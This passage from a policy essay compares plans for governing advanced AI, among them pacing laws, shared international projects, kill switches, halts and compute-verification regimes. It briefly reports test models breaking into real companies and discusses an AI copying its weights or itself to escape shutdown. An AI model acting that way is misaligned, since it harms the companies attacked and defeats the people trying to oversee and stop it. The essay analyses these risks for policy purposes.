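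Kupor and other officials also expect the laws that protect investors to enforce the promises. A company that misled its shareholders about a safety audit could face heavy penalties. But those laws punish false statements rather than dangerous products, so a company could truthfully tell investors that its next model might escape control and then train it anyway.

On December 3 the companies accepted deadlines. By the end of the month, each is to set up a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

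These are useful steps, and a good auditor might have noticed that Anthropic's test environments were connected to the internet. But the auditors will work for the companies they examine, and the published commitments don't let them halt a training run. The government has so far used its strongest powers over AI to gain military access and keep models away from foreigners, and has relied mostly on promises to prevent accidents.

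### Beijing's control over its labs

The Chinese government has more ways to put pressure on its AI companies, but they also remain private or partly private. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider taking over a lab if it became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious safety or political incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licensing, direct instructions and compulsory access to models. China's current five-year plan mentions evaluating AI models and managing risks throughout their use.

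Beijing's powers should let it stop a dangerous project more easily than Washington, which had to improvise with export controls. But a government can use the same powers to silence an engineer who reports a problem, as Soviet officials silenced doctors in Sverdlovsk. It is also unclear how much Beijing's reviewers worry about loss of control, since "controllable" in Chinese policy can also mean independent of foreign suppliers or obedient to the Party.

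The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry. By contrast, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. Chinese analysts treat this, and the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic, as proof that Washington won't let a company's safety rules constrain national security. Some American analysts believe Chinese labs are already effectively state labs. Each government could therefore mistake the other's partial control of its companies for a secret national project, and start its own in response.

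## Do the alternatives deal with loss of control any better?

Without owning a lab of its own, a government that fears losing control of AI can regulate companies, share a project with its allies or negotiate a halt. Each plan should be judged, as a national project would be, by whether it gives developers more time to look for faults, improves the safety work or lets somebody stop a dangerous training run, and by whether it still does some good if a rival refuses to take part.

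### Regulating private companies

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. At the end of November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he rejects a general pause but outlines a law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
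- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability could go no further without matching improvements in safety and security.

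In June he wanted the state to be able to block a release. The new plan also covers training and internal use, which matter more for loss of control because the Claude models that attacked real companies did so during tests.

The wait would give people time to examine a model before it helped design its successor. Two analyses estimate how much the wait would slow AI progress: *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

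| Length of the wait | Delay before AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay before superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The delays are short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two". If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, even one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months.

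Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The fixes probably helped more than the delay itself, which Lifland estimates would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but his company chose 14, which is a good argument for a law that makes every company wait.

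The power to block a training run would provide a real way to stop, but somebody would have to judge when a risk was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined procedure, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while the science of measuring these risks is so weak, but would still rather the government made them than the companies.

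David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they should restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. But the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*), and a startup that can pay to train a frontier model can probably pay for an audit.

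Sacks's objection would become stronger over time, because training a model of any given capability gets cheaper every year. If the law defined the frontier by a fixed level of capability, it would eventually cover small developers. If the definition rose with the best models, the law would soon exempt models as capable as the ones that worry people today, including some that anyone can download.

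The plan's main weakness is that it binds only American companies. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. A lead of about seven months leaves room for a four-month delay, but not for one of a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which American regulation could not provide without an agreement with China.

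By early December, Congress had passed no such law. OpenAI's leaders had made a similar proposal on the same day as Amodei. Under theirs, labs would have shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and a lab would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

### Opening the company to foreign investors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made many of these worries famous, would keep AGI privately owned but let people and governments worldwide buy shares. In the fullest version of the plan, described in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025), a single American company sells stock to individuals, pension funds and governments everywhere. Even rival states could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government could help the company get ahead by subsidizing it, restricting its competitors'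 access to chips, and letting it buy those competitors.

The government could also block unsafe products or halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose special punitive taxes on it. Some of the data centers would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke that promise.

Bostrom prefers this to a new international body because property law is old and well tested, and because powerful shareholders would want to protect it. A rival government with a large stake would also lose less by coming second, so it would have less reason to race.

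This would work much better for sharing money than for sharing military power. A Chinese leader who thought AGI could disable China's nuclear weapons would want a say in how the company used it, and dividends would not provide one. Bostrom suggests that some shares could carry a thousand votes and the rest one, with the thousand-vote shares reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 1% of the shares carried a thousand votes, they would have about 91% of the total. Bostrom says these numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread. But the more evenly the company spread them, the less willing Washington would be to host it.

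The plan also does little to improve safety work directly. Bostrom leaves the detailed safety rules to governments and doesn't cover them in his paper. A single company with official help might have a long enough lead to slow down, but he is equally open to having several companies compete, which he says would be close to the current situation. The chance of losing control would then depend almost entirely on regulation.

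### A project shared by several countries

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wants governments to build AGI together. He bases his plan on Intelsat, the organization that the United States and other countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential for making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban all other frontier training on their territory.

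The ban would end the race among the members' own companies. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time during very rapid AI progress could be hugely valuable. The members would also agree on what values to train into the AI, and he wants them to rule out loyalty to any one country or person.

The allies' power to restrain the United States depends on the voting rules. The United States would have 52% of the votes, the other founders 15% between them, and other countries the rest. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not when to train one. Training would have to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could start a training run even if all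 its allies opposed it.

The allies would have a physical check as well. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. This would give them more power to stop the project than any other plan does, because one worried government could act without winning a vote. However, MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept this, and he mentions a milder version in which each founding country could destroy only its own chips. Neither version would stop an AI system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

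He would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could take them and leave. This would protect stored copies well, but to use the model, the project would have to reassemble the weights on working chips, where a spy or the model itself might be able to copy them.

China could buy a share as an ordinary member. Countries that stayed out but didn't train their own large models would still get some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. If China refused anyway, the project would still be in a race, and nine governments might be slower than one to agree on how to respond.

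MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and is less sure of the idea than when he first wrote it. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will improve its own software fairly modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If a sudden leap is less likely, the case for such an unusual institution is weaker.

### Halting AGI and keeping the tools

Tegmark's plan would provide the most time, because it sets no date for AGI. He compares AGI to a drug that regulators have not approved. In *The Hopium Wars*, he proposes that each country adopt AI safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. AI tools that met the standards could be sold. A developer of AGI would first have to show that the risk was below a set limit. He notes that regulators require the chance of a reactor meltdown to be below one in a million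 per year. For potentially uncontrollable systems, the standards would cover development as well as sale.

This gives companies a strong reason to do safety work, since they could make money from AGI only after learning to control it. But nobody can yet calculate such a number for an advanced AI system, so the standard would amount to a ban of unknown length. Tegmark accepts this and thinks AGI is worth waiting another couple of decades for.

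The line between tools and AGI has also become harder to draw since 2024. Tegmark defines tools as controllable systems with specific goals. A coding agent that works alone for a day has a specific goal, but so did the models that broke into real companies. If regulators took the definition literally, they might have to withdraw products that businesses already depend on. Under a looser reading, companies could keep improving their "tools" until they could do most of the work of building AGI.

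Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt standards separately and then pressure other countries to follow. He says much less about what should happen if China doesn't adopt them. Lifland's answer is more complete. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while their government tried to slow China down.

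The initial pause would carry limited risk. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the United States could stop for about seven months before they caught up, and it could restart earlier. But a government might misjudge when to restart, because it would have to guess what its rival was doing in secret.

### How states could check an agreement

The easiest way to check an agreement to limit training would be to track chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later confirm that it was in the right data center. Large data centers are also hard to hide.

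Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. A company might have to save copies of its model at intervals during training, and inspectors could then rerun a random sample of the training steps between those copies on their own machines. If the results matched, the chips had probably done what the company said. The company would have to show inspectors some valuable secrets, or use equipment that could confirm the results without revealing those secrets.

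Some violations would be much harder to detect:

- A country might use smuggled chips, or chips from its own factories that it never declared.
- A developer might divide a training run among many small sites.
- Researchers might find a better training method in small experiments that looked like ordinary work.
- A company might use a finished model to do AI research while claiming that the chips were serving customers.

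The last of these would also be a problem for Amodei's waiting period. Evaluators with employee-like access might notice it, but China and the United States are unlikely to give each other's evaluators that much access to their labs.

MacAskill's draft treaty requires permission for training runs above 10^27 operations. A good AI chip from 2023 can do roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second, so a run of that size would take about 290,000 such chips working for 100 days. They would use as much electricity as more than 300,000 American homes, so a country would struggle to hide them. However, better algorithms would steadily weaken any limit on computing power.

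If better methods keep halving the computing power needed about every eight months, developers could get the same result four years later with one sixty-fourth as much. The run would then take about 4,500 chips, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building. To stop developers from reaching the same abilities, the parties would have to cut the limit to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations and inspect far more places.

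Over the two decades that Tegmark is willing to wait, the limit on computing power would have to fall about a billionfold, to a run that one chip could finish within an hour. Progress would almost certainly slow long before that, especially if states restricted AI research, but such a limit can't sustain a halt indefinitely. MacAskill would let the international body change its threshold as methods improved. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which would slow the discovery of better methods. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from ordinary use, one of the hardest things to check.

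No inspection system would catch everything, but a state that is willing to hold back if its rival does may need only reasonable confidence that the rival is holding back. Even if inspections failed to catch a country that cheated, they would probably slow its training of models, because it would have to hide its chips.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks between the two governments are far from any of this. After the September summit, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel as a step toward cooperation on safety.

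A channel for the United States and China to report AI accidents to each other could be useful. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, American officials could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. The two governments might also be able to help each other find and shut down copies of the agent. But the channel doesn't limit what either country may build.

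Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), neither side included this agreement in its written statements.

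| | What the governments announced | What leaders or officials said |
|---|---|---|
| September | Talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | |
| November | China's general statement that AI should stay under human control | Trump: some joint guardrails are needed. Bessent: people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI |

None of these commitments limits training, lets inspectors into a data center or requires either country to stop anything. The statements about human control are a reasonable starting point for a treaty, because they suggest that both governments at least want to appear concerned about the problem. But "human control" could mean anything from a general approving every strike to a company being able to switch off its own model.

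### Keeping options open

Researchers at RAND have proposed strategies for a government that doesn't know which of these plans will work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the "Freedom of Action" strategy in *Import AI 473* (2026). The United States would spend money now on AI safety, on ways to track computing power and verify agreements, on modernizing its security agencies, and on emergency plans. It would then choose between more drastic strategies as it learned more. RAND's researchers identify five uncertainties that should guide the choice:

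| What the government might learn | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| AI will soon be too dangerous to be worth its benefits | Buying time and building defenses |
| People cannot coexist safely with advanced AI | Restricting or suppressing its development |
| States can restrain themselves together | A verified global halt, or another cooperative plan |
| One country could gain a decisive lead and keep it | Going alone, if the United States expects to stay ahead |
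| Controls on technology can stop foreign AI programs | Halting at home and preventing others from continuing |

This is sensible because most of the measures would help under several of the plans. Tools for verifying an agreement take years to develop, and a president who decided in a crisis to negotiate a halt would need them immediately. The weakness is that waiting rules out some options. If AI progress at leading companies has doubled in speed, a government that waits for better evidence may be too late to stop its rivals from training systems it might want to prevent. A halt also becomes harder to verify each year as algorithms improve.

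Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles another strategy on RAND's list, "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to produce safety as a byproduct. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Some of his company's rivals would disagree. Keeping options open requires spending, and a government that fails to decide will get acceleration by default.

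Under the "Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller also developed at RAND, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The strategy is inspired by the developments that made the Cold War more stable. Some of these measures would help against an AI system that nobody controlled, since a power grid that can withstand Chinese hackers can probably withstand some rogue agents too. But the strategy wouldn't give developers more time to find faults, or give anyone new power to stop a developer, so it would need to be combined with regulation or an agreement.

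### Which plans leave room for a state project

A government could combine some of these plans with a project of its own, but others would rule one out.

| Plan | Could it include a government-controlled project? |
|---|---|
| Regulated private development | Yes, if an independent regulator could also block the government's own training runs |
| Open global investment | No, because investors rely on a promise that the government will not take over |
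| A multinational project | Yes, it is one, but members could not run a separate project at the frontier |
| A halt to AGI | Only a project that worked on safety research or controllable tools |
| Freedom of Action | Yes, as one of the options it keeps open |
| Rideout | Yes, though it gives little reason for a crash program |

If a government began with regulation, inspections and a register of chips, it could still create a national project later, and would know more about whether it needed one. Changing course would be harder after starting a national project, because foreign investors would be less likely to trust a promise not to nationalize a company, and China would have more reason to suspect that an American offer to halt AGI development was a trick.
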